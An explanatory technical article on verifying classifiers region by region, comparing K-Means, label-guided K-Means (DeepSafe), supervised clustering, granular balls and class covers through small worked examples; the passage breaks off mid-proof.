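# Partitioning data with and without labels to verify classifiers region by region

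## What does it mean to check a classifier region by region?

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input may be the pixel values of a photograph or a handful of sensor readings, and the label may be a digit, a road sign or a steering command. Engineers usually judge a classifier by running it on test inputs and counting the mistakes. This is a concern when a mistake can kill someone, because a finite test set can't include every input the classifier will meet. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the classifier behaves correctly on every input in some infinite set. Checking region by region means doing this for one part of the input space at a time. Someone picks a region, states which label the classifier should return there, and runs a program that either proves it always does or finds an input for which it doesn't.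 Much of the difficulty lies in stating the correct label.

### Three labellings of one line

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. Its input is a single number x. They trained it on five points, labelled A at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 and B at 0.7 and 1.0 (A and B replace the paper's 0 and 1). The trained classifier outputs B if 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero and A otherwise, so it switches from A to B at about x = 0.6946.

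That gives data labels at five points and the classifier's outputs everywhere. The true labelling, which gives each input the label it ought to have, is known only at those five points, so its switch from A to B could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. If it lies at 0.6, the classifier labels every data point correctly but mislabels every input between 0.6 and 0.6946.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, write c(x) for the true label of x and f(x) for the classifier's output. A classifier is perfect if f and c agree. A data label records c at one point, and the record is sometimes wrong. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that look alike to people but carry different labels. For images, c exists only for what Li and colleagues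 call meaningful inputs, because most combinations of pixel values are noise, which has no true label.

### Regions and clusters

A region is a set of inputs with a stated shape, usually a ball, which contains all inputs within a given distance (the radius) of a centre. The ball's shape depends on the distance measure. For example, the points (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) are two inputs with two features each.

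| Distance | How to compute it | From (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) | Shape of the ball in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute differences | 1.2 | diamond |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared differences | about 0.85 | disc |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute difference | 0.6 | square |

The point (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the L1 ball of radius 1 around the origin but inside the L2 and L-infinity balls of the same radius. The three distances differ much more when there are more features. Two MNIST images that differ by 0.1 in each of their 784 pixels are 0.1 apart in L-infinity distance, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1, so a radius is meaningful only if we know which distance it uses. A box is a region that gives each feature its own lower and upper limit, and an L-infinity ball is a box with equal sides.

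A partition divides the whole space into cells so that every input falls in exactly one of them. Cutting the toy line at 0.5 produces a partition, but the intervals from 0.25 to 0.45 and from 0.7 to 1.0 do not form one, because an input at 0.5 falls in neither and no proof about those intervals covers it.

A cluster is a finite group of data points, whereas a region normally contains infinitely many unseen inputs. Clustering algorithms such as K-Means partition the data by assigning each point to one cluster, but balls drawn around the clusters will usually leave gaps and may overlap.

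The standard measure of how well clusters line up with labels is purity, the share of data points that carry the majority label of their own cluster:

purity = (1/N) · Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

Here N is the number of data points and nₖⱼ is the number of points in cluster k with label j. The textbook section *Evaluation of clustering* gives an example with 17 items in three clusters. The majority labels account for 5, 4 and 3 items, so the purity is 12/17, or about 0.71. A cluster is label-pure when all its points have the same label. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, and purity is 1 when every point has its own cluster, so a high value may only reflect a large number of clusters.

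### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, a region and a condition on the output, and tries to determine whether the condition holds for every input in the region. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the general problem as whether the output satisfies Ψ for every x that satisfies the input condition Φ. On the toy line, we can do this check by hand. Suppose the region runs from 0.35 to 0.65 and the condition is "the output is A". The score 0.932x − 0.647 rises with x, so it is highest at the right-hand end, where it is about −0.04. Since this is below zero, the output is A throughout the region, and one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If the region instead runs from 0.55 to 0.75, the score at the right-hand end is about +0.05, so 0.75 is a counterexample, an input in the region for which the condition fails.

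Neural networks are harder to check because they stack many non-linear steps, and the highest score may not be at a corner of the region. The leading tools compute an upper bound on the difference between any rival label's score and the desired label's score. If the bound is negative, no rival can match the desired label in that region, and the proof is done. If the bound is too loose to decide, the tools split the region and bound each piece. In the toy example, a bound of +0.02 would be too loose, because it would prove nothing even though the true maximum is −0.04. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) points out that small regions help because many of the non-linear steps behave linearly within them.

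There are therefore three possible answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. A timeout counts as inconclusive. The yearly verification competition scores tools similarly. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

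The heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns "proved", the condition holds throughout the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, with a proof where the condition holds and a counterexample where it fails. Reluplex, the verifier that Gopinath and colleagues used, is both. Many faster tools give up completeness by replacing the non-linear steps with simpler approximations. Geng and colleagues note that these tools can return an inconclusive result even when the condition is true. Complete verifiers take time that grows exponentially in the worst case, which is why they struggle with deep networks, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. It still ran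 out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 small regions, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice. The theory treats a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) takes its title from this gap. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, the tool in fourth place had 94, and an early prototype had 955. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples very slightly outside the region, so in principle one tool could prove a condition, another could refute it, and both could score as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie strictly within the stated limits.

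### From single points to regions

The condition that researchers check most often is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input v, with radius ε, if

f(x) = f(v) for every x within distance ε of v.

Only outputs appear in this definition. A classifier that gives the wrong label at v and everywhere around it is locally robust there.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) observes that most verification work still targets this property. In practice, researchers choose some test inputs, draw a small ball around each, and report the share of balls with a proof. But a proof for one ball does not extend to inputs outside it, and the results for a sample of balls may be a poor guide to the results for others. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) checked 100 test inputs per network and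 split them into two halves. For networks that look for frost in photographs of Mars and differed only in their random training seed, the correlation between the number of proofs on each half was as low as 0.31. On MNIST, the two halves agreed closely.

The balls are also tiny. The largest radius in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than that in L-infinity distance. Geng and colleagues found that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls using a small neighbourhood of a data point as the specification "extremely overfitted", which seems fair, because it specifies what the classifier should do on little beyond the data itself.

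Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier on real-valued inputs that uses at least two labels can be locally robust everywhere, giving nearby inputs the same label wherever they are. If one input has output A and another has output B, the output must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different outputs. On the toy line, this point is 0.6946. Someone who tested only the training points would find robustness up to a radius of about 0.0054, set by the training point at 0.7, and would miss the point where robustness fails.

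Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem does not support their conclusion that certifying robustness is futile. A proof about the ball around 0.7 is still correct for that ball, but a few such proofs do not establish that the whole classifier is robust. They also assume that every point of the space is a possible input, which is not true for photographs. A good classifier has to change its output at the real boundary between classes, so a change somewhere is not in itself a defect. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra label, meaning "cannot certify", for inputs too close to the boundary. Gopinath and colleagues instead look for regions that are larger than the neighbourhood of one point and stay clear of the boundary. Their method, DeepSafe, finds candidate regions by clustering the data with the help of the labels.

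### When a region holds two true labels

In the earlier region from 0.35 to 0.65, the true label switches from A to B at 0.6, so even a perfect classifier fails any condition that requires a single label throughout. If the condition requires A, the verifier correctly returns 0.62 as a counterexample, because the classifier answers B there, even though B is the true label. If the condition requires B, the classifier violates it at 0.4, where it correctly answers A.

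The classifier that Izza and Marques-Silva trained, however, passes "always A" here, as the pencil calculation showed, although it is wrong on every input from 0.6 to 0.65. So the check rejects the perfect classifier but passes the faulty one. We can't see this problem in the data, because the region's only data point, at 0.4, has label A, which makes the cluster label-pure. Gopinath and colleagues list both failures among the threats to their method, as invalid adversarial examples and invalid safety regions.

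The obvious fix is to require the classifier to give the true label at each input, f(x) = c(x). Li and colleagues list this among three common versions of robustness and note that it can be measured only where true labels are available throughout the neighbourhood. Someone who had all those labels would have little need for the classifier. Another version requires the classifier to give every input in the ball the true label of the centre. This is practical because it needs only one label, but it is the right requirement only if the true label is the same across the ball. A region is label-pure in the stronger sense if every meaningful input in it, seen or unseen, has the same true label. Li and colleagues warn that an ordinary ball may cross a class boundary or include meaningless inputs.

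A useful region, then, must have one correct label throughout and be large enough to matter. These requirements conflict because a larger region is more likely to cross the true boundary between labels. Balls of radius 0.01 around the five training points each have one correct label, but together they cover only 8% of the line from 0 to 1. Balls of radius 0.15 cover the whole line, but the one around 0.7 extends down to 0.55, past the true boundary at 0.6. In a real problem, nobody knows where that boundary is when choosing the radius.

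## How do K-Means and label-guided K-Means divide the same data?

DeepSafe sorts the labelled inputs into clusters and sets each region's radius from the distances between the cluster's points and their centre, so the user does not have to choose a radius by hand. It forms the clusters with label-guided K-Means, a modified version of K-Means. Mahon and Lapata (2025), in *K\*-Means*, call K-Means the most widely used clustering algorithm. Ordinary K-Means groups inputs by similarity alone, while the label-guided version also uses their labels.

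Ten data points on a line are enough to show how the two differ.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | A | A | A |

The points at the low end lie close together and have mixed labels. The four points at the high end are widely spaced and all labelled A.

### The K-Means algorithm

K-Means divides the data into k clusters, and the user has to choose k in advance. Each cluster has a centroid, which is the average of its points. The textbook chapter *Cluster Analysis* gives the example of the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (6, 2), whose centroid is (3, 2). The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

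squared error = Σᵢ Σ ‖x − cᵢ‖², where the inner sum runs over the points x in cluster i

Here cᵢ is the centroid of cluster i, and ‖x − cᵢ‖ is the L2 distance from x to that centroid. Trying every possible division would take far too long on a real data set, so K-Means starts from k initial centroids and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each point to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.

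It stops when no point changes cluster. The following table shows a run on the ten points with k = 2 and deliberately poor initial centroids at 0 and 1.

| Round | First cluster | Second cluster | Error after step 1 | New centroids | Error after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 42 | 5,193.8 | 0 and 19.5 | 2,113.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 9.5 | 10.5 to 42 | 1,411.5 | 4.2 and 30.9 | 673.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 10.5 | 30 to 42 | 297.0 | 5.25 and 36 | 186.4 |

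In a fourth round nothing moves, so the run ends there.

Neither step can raise the error. In step 1, a point changes cluster only if that brings it closer to a centroid. Step 2 moves each centroid to the mean of its n points, which is the position with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. This lowers the error by exactly n times the squared distance moved. In round 1, for example, the second centroid has nine points and moves by 18.5, so its move lowers the error by 9 × 18.5², which accounts for the whole drop from 5,193.8 to 2,113.5. There are only finitely many ways to divide the data, so the process has to stop.

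K-Means may stop at a poor division, though. *Cluster Analysis* shows this with four natural clusters arranged as two distant pairs. If one pair starts with one centroid and the other with three, no centroid crosses the gap, so K-Means merges the two clusters in the first pair and splits a cluster in the second. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times from random starts and keep the result with the lowest error, but with many clusters, every run may still produce a poor division.

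K-Means does not use the labels, so any match between clusters and labels has to come from the data. If we shuffled the As and Bs at random among the ten points, K-Means would return the same clusters.

### Purity rises with k, mostly

Ten points on a line are few enough that we can find the best possible division under the K-Means objective for every k. The next table shows these divisions, which a K-Means run can miss if its starting centers are poorly chosen.

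| k | Best clusters | Squared error | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten points | 2,455.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 to 10.5; 30 to 42 | 186.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 to 2.5; 8 to 10.5; 30 to 42 | 86.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | as for 3, with the high group in two pieces | 22.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | as for 3, with the high group in three pieces | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | as for 3, with the high group in four single points | 6.3 | 0.8 |
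| 7 | as for 6, with one of the mixed trios in two pieces | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | as for 6, with both mixed trios in two pieces | 1.0 | 1 |

Purity stays at 0.8 from k = 3 to k = 6. Throughout that range, the clusters from 0 to 2.5 and from 8 to 10.5 are mixed but compact. Splitting the first would lower the squared error by only 2.7, while splitting the high group lowers it by 64, so the extra clusters go to the high group even though it was already pure.

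Purity can fall when k increases, because the best division into k + 1 clusters may not come from splitting a cluster of the best division into k. For example, suppose four labeled points lie at 0 (A), 4 (A), 6 (B) and 10 (B). With k = 2, the best clusters are {0, 4} and {6, 10}, and purity is 1. With k = 3, the best clusters are {0}, {4, 6} and {10}, and purity falls to 0.75 because {4, 6} contains both labels.

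The squared error is no help in choosing k, since its lowest possible value keeps falling until every point has its own cluster. Mahon and Lapata's algorithm, K\*-Means, chooses k by description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write the data down. A division of n points with d features into k clusters costs

k · d · m + n · log k + ½ · squared error

where m is the number of bits for one stored number. The first term pays for the centroids, the second for recording which cluster each point is in, and the third for the points' distances from their centroids. As k grows the first two terms rise and the third falls, and the algorithm splits and merges clusters to bring the total down. On the ten points the cost is lowest at k = 4 for any m from 2 to 27. That is a reasonable summary of where the points lie, but its purity is still 0.8. A method that picks k without labels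 has no reason to pick the k that makes the clusters pure.

### When clusters do match classes

If the classes are compact and far apart, K-Means can recover them without seeing a label. Kumar and Kannan (2010), in *Clustering with Spectral Norm and the k-means Algorithm*, prove a version of this that assumes nothing about how the data arose. Suppose the data consist of k groups, where group r has nᵣ points and mean μᵣ. Take a point of group r and project it onto the straight line from μᵣ to the mean μₛ of another group. The point satisfies their proximity condition if, for every other group s, its projection lies closer to μᵣ than to μₛ by at least

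Δᵣₛ = c · k · (1/√nᵣ + 1/√nₛ) · ‖A − C‖

Here c is a large constant, and A − C is the matrix that lists each point's displacement from its group's mean. Its spectral norm ‖A − C‖, divided by the square root of the number of points, is the largest standard deviation of those displacements in any direction. Each point must therefore lie on its own group's side of the midpoint by many standard deviations.

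If every point satisfies the condition, Kumar and Kannan's algorithm puts every point in the right group. It first projects the data onto the best-fitting k-dimensional subspace and finds a near-optimal clustering there, then runs ordinary K-Means starting from that clustering's centroids. If a share ε of the points fails the condition, the share of points put in the wrong group is at most of the order of k²ε. This bound is very weak even with ten groups and half a percent of failing points, because k²ε is already 0.5.

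*Improved Spectral-Norm Bounds for Clustering* (Awasthi and Sheffet, 2012) removes the factor k from the required margin. If all points satisfy this weaker condition, its method still recovers every group exactly. If a share ε of the points fails it, the share of misplaced points is at most ε plus a term of order 1/c⁴, which no longer grows with the number of groups.

These conditions are demanding. Awasthi and Sheffet note that c = 100 is sufficient, which for two groups of equal size puts the means hundreds of standard deviations apart. In practice, much less separation seems to be enough, at least for round clusters. Mahon and Lapata simulated data sets of 1,000 two-dimensional points from up to 50 clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. K\*-Means found the exact number of clusters in 99% of the data sets when the centres were at least 5 apart, in 25% when the minimum distance was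 3, and in 9% when it was 2.

The classes in the ten-point example fall far short of this separation. The mean is 21.9 for the A points and 7.5 for the B points, a gap of 14.4. Even with c = 1, Kumar and Kannan's condition would need a gap of about 86, and the weaker condition about 43. The A points at 0, 1 and 8 are closer to the B mean than to their own. Class A has one part at each end of the line, so its mean falls in the empty stretch between them and represents neither part.

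Such mismatches are common. Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010), in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, object to the practice of grading clustering algorithms by class labels. One class may split into several natural clusters, or several classes may be so alike that they form a single cluster. Outliers belong to no cluster but still have class labels, so an algorithm that correctly sets them aside gets a lower score. There may also be several sensible ways to group the same objects, and only one of them matches the labels. Färber and colleagues add that the purpose of clustering is often to find structure the labels miss.

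K-Means can cluster data well and still produce clusters with low purity. But verifying a classifier requires clusters to which a single correct label might apply, so a mixed cluster is unusable even if it is a natural grouping of the data.

### Label-guided K-Means

Gopinath and colleagues keep K-Means and add a rule about when to run it again:

1. Set k to the number of different labels in the data and run K-Means.
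2. Check the labels in each resulting cluster, and leave a cluster alone if all its points have the same label.
3. If a cluster has mixed labels, run K-Means on that cluster alone, with k set to the number of different labels in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every cluster is label-pure.

They use every input whose correct label they know, including the validation and test sets. If no labelled data are available, they suggest generating random inputs and labelling them with the trained network. A person then has to check the labels, because otherwise any mistakes the network made would be treated as correct.

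On the ten points there are two labels, so the first run has k = 2 and produces the groups 0 to 10.5 and 30 to 42. The high group is all A, and the procedure never touches it again. The low group has three As and three Bs, so K-Means runs on it with k = 2 and separates 0, 1 and 2.5 from 8, 9.5 and 10.5. Both trios are mixed. The best split of the first is {0, 1} and {2.5}, and the best split of the second is {8} and {9.5, 10.5}. Every cluster is now pure and the procedure ends with five:

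{0, 1} A, {2.5} B, {8} A, {9.5, 10.5} B, {30, 34, 38, 42} A

The label changes four times from left to right on this line, so the minimum number of pure intervals is five.

The procedure doesn't always find the minimum number of pure clusters, because the labels determine only which clusters to split and into how many pieces. Ordinary K-Means still determines where the cuts go. For example, if the points 0, 5 and 10 are labeled A and the point 11 is labeled B, a single cut between 10 and 11 would give two pure clusters. K-Means instead groups 10 with 11, because they are close, and separates them from 0 and 5. A second split then separates 10 from 11, giving three clusters.

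### Does it always finish, and with the same answer?

The procedure finishes as long as every split breaks a mixed cluster into at least two smaller ones, because n points allow at most n − 1 such splits. With L2 distance, K-Means guarantees this if the initial centroids sit on data points in at least two different places. Each centroid is then closest to the data point it sits on, so the first assignment produces more than one cluster. Later assignments can't put all the points in one cluster. That would require every point in some other cluster to lie closer to one particular centroid than to its own. The mean of those points would then also lie closer to that centroid, which is impossible because their mean is their own centroid.

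The exception is a pair of identical inputs with different labels. Both inputs are the same distance from any given centroid, so no split can separate them, and the procedure would run forever unless someone removes them or adds a stopping rule. The procedure will separate the MNIST images that look alike but carry different labels, possibly into very small clusters, as long as they differ in at least one pixel.

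The answer depends on the initial centroids. Suppose each split of the ten-point example starts from two of the cluster's own points, picked at random. The first two splits come out as described whichever points we pick, but the splits of the two trios can vary. If the split of 0, 1 and 2.5 starts from 0 and 1, the first assignment gives {0} and {1, 2.5}, with centroids at 0 and 1.75. The point at 1 is closer to 1.75 than to 0, so K-Means stops there. The cluster {1, 2.5} is mixed and needs another split, which leaves three single points where two clusters would have been enough. This happens for one of the three possible starting pairs, and the other trio behaves the same way. The procedure therefore ends with five clusters with probability 4/9, six with probability 4/9, and seven with probability 1/9.

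Choosing the initial centroids with K-Means++, which *Cluster Analysis* describes, makes this less likely. K-Means++ picks the first centroid at random from the data, then picks each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. For each trio, this reduces the chance of the bad split from 33% to about 15%. One could also run the whole procedure several times and keep the run with the fewest clusters.

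### Comparing at the same number of clusters

Label-guided K-Means ends at purity 1 on the ten points, while ordinary K-Means with one cluster per label has purity 0.7. Part of this gap may come from the number of clusters, because label-guided K-Means produces five and ordinary K-Means only two.

Also, the number of clusters that label-guided K-Means needed is informative, but its final purity is not, because the procedure runs until purity reaches 1. If the labels alternated A, B, A, B along the whole line, it would still reach a purity of 1, with ten clusters of one point each.

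The fair comparison gives both methods the same number of clusters. With five clusters, label-guided K-Means has purity 1 and the best ordinary K-Means division has purity 0.8. We can also fix the purity at 1, and then ordinary K-Means needs eight clusters. This second comparison is the more practical one for verification because every cluster adds work for the verifier. Label-guided K-Means has the advantage because it leaves the high group whole, but this also increases the squared error. Its five clusters have a total squared error of 81, against 14.3 for the best five from ordinary K-Means, and nearly all of the 81 comes from that one wide cluster.

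*Evaluation of clustering* recommends another measure, normalized mutual information (NMI), for comparing divisions with different numbers of clusters. NMI is the information that the clusters give about the labels, divided by the average of the clusters' entropy and the labels' entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the points are spread over the groups, and it tends to grow with the number of groups, so many small clusters lower the score. On the ten points, label-guided K-Means scores 0.59. Ordinary K-Means scores 0.22 with five clusters and 0.46 with eight, even though the eight are pure. NMI is a useful summary, but its penalty for extra clusters is unrelated to the computation a verifier run needs. The number of clusters at a given purity is easier to interpret.

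The size of the advantage depends on the data. Label-guided K-Means does better on the ten points because the class with the widest spread also has a stretch where no other class appears. When the classes are compact and well separated, ordinary K-Means finds them on its first attempt, so label-guided K-Means stops after its first run and the two methods give the same clusters.

### From a cluster to a region

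K-Means can turn clusters into regions because every input in the space, seen or unseen, has a nearest centroid. In the ten-point example, the successive splits cut the line at 1.5, 5.25, 9 and about 20.6, and each resulting cell gets the label of its cluster. The cells cover the whole line, but an input at 20 gets label B even though it is nearly ten units from the nearest data point.

Gopinath and colleagues instead use balls centered on each cluster's centroid. A ball of radius R, the largest distance from the centroid to any of the cluster's points, contains the whole cluster. They expect inputs deep inside this ball to share one label, but they are less sure about its edge, where data may be sparse and another class may begin. Balls around clusters with different labels may also overlap, which would leave the correct label in the overlap unclear. So they use a smaller ball as the region,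 with radius r, the average distance from the centroid to the cluster's points. Their working hypothesis is that every input in this smaller ball has the cluster's label as its true label.

They then rank the clusters by density, defined as the number of points divided by the average distance (n/r). They discard low-density clusters on the grounds that a few scattered points are weak evidence about the space between them. The results for the five clusters in the example are as follows.

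| Cluster | Label | Centroid | R | r | Region | Density n/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 only | undefined |
| 8 | A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 only | undefined |
| 9.5, 10.5 | B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 4 |
| 30, 34, 38, 42 | A | 36 | 6 | 4 | 32 to 40 | 1 |

The wide cluster shrinks from R = 6 to r = 4, and its region no longer contains 30 and 42, two of its four members. Using the average distance as the radius always excludes some members unless all the points are equally far from the centroid. The loss can be large even when the radius shrinks only slightly. If points fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, their average distance from the center is 5/6 of the full radius, but about 60% of them lie further out than that average.

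Two of the five clusters are single points, with radius 0. Checking such a region means running the classifier once on an input whose label we already know. Gopinath and colleagues suggest two explanations for a large number of single-input or very small clusters. There may be too few training inputs in that part of the space, or, where the data are dense, noise or irrelevant features may be making the algorithm split repeatedly. In the second case, they recommend clustering on a smaller set of more relevant features.

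Density is a rough guide because it divides the number of points by a distance rather than a volume, so the ranking favours large clusters over small ones that are equally tightly packed. In five dimensions, a ball with twice the radius has 32 times the volume. If it is just as tightly packed, it has 32 times as many points and 16 times the density score.

In the ten-point example it works the other way, because the large cluster is sparse. Its region, from 32 to 40, makes up eight of the ten units of length that the regions cover, but it ranks last. Keeping only the two clusters with density 4 covers 2 of the line's 42 units, under 5%. Keeping the large cluster as well raises coverage to 24%, but requires assuming that the true label is A throughout the region from 32 to 40, based on the two data points inside it and the two just outside.

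## Which other methods use labels to form regions?

Label-guided K-Means uses the labels to decide which clusters to split, but not where to cut them. In other methods, the labels also affect where the cuts fall, where the regions are centred or how large they are. Most of these methods come from research on building classifiers or summarising data and were not designed for verification. The ten points from the previous section are enough to compare them: 0 (A), 1 (A), 2.5 (B), 8 (A), 9.5 (B), 10.5 (B), then 30, 34, 38 and 42 (all A).

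### Supervised clustering

Eick, Zeidat and Zhao (2005), in *Supervised Clustering*, combine purity and the number of clusters in a single score. A clustering with k clusters scores

q = impurity + β · √((k − c)/n)

where n is the number of data points, c is the number of classes, and impurity is one minus purity. Lower scores are better. The second term is a penalty for extra clusters, which is zero when k is below c, and the user chooses its weight β. The square root makes the first few extra clusters the most expensive. Zeidat, Eick and Zhao (2006), in a follow-up report called *Supervised Clustering: Algorithms and Applications*, justify this by saying that one more cluster changes the result more when k is small.

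On the ten points, five pure clusters score 0.55β. Three clusters (0 to 8, 9.5 to 10.5 and 30 to 42) leave only the B at 2.5 in the minority and score 0.1 + 0.32β. A single cluster scores 0.3. Lower scores are better, so the five pure clusters are best if β is below about 0.43, the three clusters are best between 0.43 and 0.63, and a single cluster is best above that. A larger β therefore favors fewer clusters over purer ones.

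Eick and colleagues search for a low score with a hill-climbing algorithm called SRIDHCR:

1. Pick between c + 1 and 2c data points at random as representatives, and assign every point to its nearest representative.
2. Compute q for every set of representatives that differs from the current one by one addition or one removal.
3. Move to the best of these sets if it has a lower q, or an equal q and more representatives, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
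4. Repeat from new random starts and keep the best result.

In one run on 150 iris flowers of three species, the algorithm started with five representatives and a purity of 0.913. Adding four more raised the purity to 0.987. Removing three then lowered q further without changing the purity, and the run ended with six clusters.

Eick and colleagues compared SRIDHCR with PAM, an unsupervised method that also picks data points as representatives but minimises the average distance to them. On 846 vehicle outlines from four classes, with 65 clusters each, SRIDHCR reached a purity of 0.835 and PAM 0.701. About one vehicle in six was still in a SRIDHCR cluster where most vehicles had a different label. SRIDHCR's clusters were also looser, with an average distance to the representative of 0.062, compared with 0.044 for PAM.

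The search often gets stuck, and the starting size seems to matter a lot. With β at 0.4, Zeidat and colleagues ran SRIDHCR 1,000 times on the vehicle data from each of three starting sizes. The best score (lower is better) was 0.260 starting from 5 representatives, 0.232 from 75 and 0.241 from 300. They recommend a slower evolutionary search, but it scored 0.247, which is worse than SRIDHCR's best scores from 75 and 300.

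Each region consists of the inputs that are closer to one representative than to any other. The regions fill the whole space without overlapping. With L2 distance they have flat sides, so a class with a curved or hollow shape needs several. In a two-dimensional test, SRIDHCR covered one large circular class with five clusters and no loss of purity.

Demiriz, Bennett and Embrechts (2002), in *A Genetic Algorithm Approach for Semi-Supervised Clustering*, weigh impurity against the spread of the clusters instead of their number. They measure impurity with the Gini index, which for one cluster is

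Gini = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of its points with label j. A pure cluster has a Gini index of 0, and the impurity of a whole clustering is the average over clusters, weighted by size. Suppose we divide 16 As and 4 Bs into two clusters of ten. If each cluster gets two Bs, the weighted Gini index is 0.32. If one cluster gets all four, it is 0.24. Purity is 0.8 both times, but only the second division includes a pure cluster that a verifier could use, so the Gini index is the better guide here.

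*An Initialization Scheme for Supervized K-means* (Lemaire, Alaoui Ismaili and Cornuéjols, 2015) uses the labels only to place one initial centroid at the mean of each class, then runs ordinary K-Means. On the ten points, the class means are 21.9 and 7.5, and K-Means converges to the familiar groups 0 to 10.5 and 30 to 42, with purity 0.7. So labels that affect only the starting centroids may make no difference to the result.

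### Granular balls

A granular ball is a ball that represents a group of similar data points. *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure, which starts with all the data in one ball and gives that ball the majority label. If the ball's purity is below a threshold T, K-Means splits it into as many child balls as it has labels, and the procedure repeats for each child. A ball's centre is the mean of its points, and its radius is their average distance from the centre or, in some versions, the largest.

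This produces the same balls as label-guided K-Means when T = 1 and the radius is the average distance. But Xia and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to build a fast classifier that tolerates wrong labels. The classifier gives a new input the label of the nearest ball.

The whole ten-point set has purity 0.7, so any threshold up to 0.7 leaves all the points in one ball labelled A. Any higher threshold produces the five pure clusters, because the mixed groups formed during splitting have purities of 1/2 and 2/3 and are split again.

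Later work mostly changes how a ball splits. Xia and colleagues speed up the split by replacing the full K-Means run with a single assignment step, which uses randomly chosen points with different labels as centres. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *GBG++* that random centres can give different balls on every run. Their method finds the most common label among the unplaced points and computes a centre and average radius from the points with that label. Every unplaced point within the radius goes into the ball, and the process repeats with the rest. They treat a single-point ball as an outlier. *QGB-WkNN* (2026) splits a group directly by class if it misses the threshold.

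Granular balls do not partition the space. *Algebraic, Topological, and Mereological Foundations of Existential Granules* (2023) points out that smaller balls cannot exactly fill a larger one. When a ball is split, each data point goes to one smaller ball, but the smaller balls leave gaps and may extend outside the original. If the radius is the average distance from the points to the center, some points lie outside their own ball. *Approximate Borderline Sampling using Granular-Ball for Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that higher purity tends to reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Using the largest distance instead puts every point inside its ball but makes overlaps between balls more likely.

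Xia and colleagues also propose an adaptive version without a threshold. It splits a ball if the children's average purity, weighted by size, is higher than the parent's. The average is higher only when some child has a different majority label from its parent, so the rule can stop too early. They therefore also split overlapping balls that have different labels. Two balls overlap if the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii. Every ball must also be purer than the whole data set. The overlap rule is the most useful part for verification, because an input in two overlapping balls with different labels would otherwise have two required labels.

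### Class covers

Class cover methods, which Priebe, DeVinney and Marchette developed, build regions outwards from single data points. To cover class A, we need a set of balls that together contain every A point and no point of any other class. The aim, as *The Distribution of the Domination Number of Class Cover Catch Digraphs* (2008) defines it, is to do this with as few balls as possible. The usual method is greedy:

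1. Around each A point, draw the largest ball that contains no point of another class. Its radius is the distance to the nearest such point, and the ball excludes its own surface.
2. Choose the ball that contains the most A points not yet covered.
3. Repeat step 2 until the chosen balls cover every A point, then do the same for the other classes.

Finding the smallest selection is NP-hard in general, according to *Classification Using Proximity Catch Digraphs (Technical Report)* (2017), so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The greedy method takes time proportional to n² for n points and uses at most 1 + ln n times the minimum number of balls, a factor of about 7.9 for 1,000 points. The result is often much closer to the minimum. To derive this limit, suppose the smallest selection has m balls. At every step those m balls contain all the points still uncovered, so one of them contains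 at least 1/m of these points, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After t steps, at most n(1 − 1/m)ᵗ points remain, which is less than one once t reaches m · ln n, so every point is then covered.

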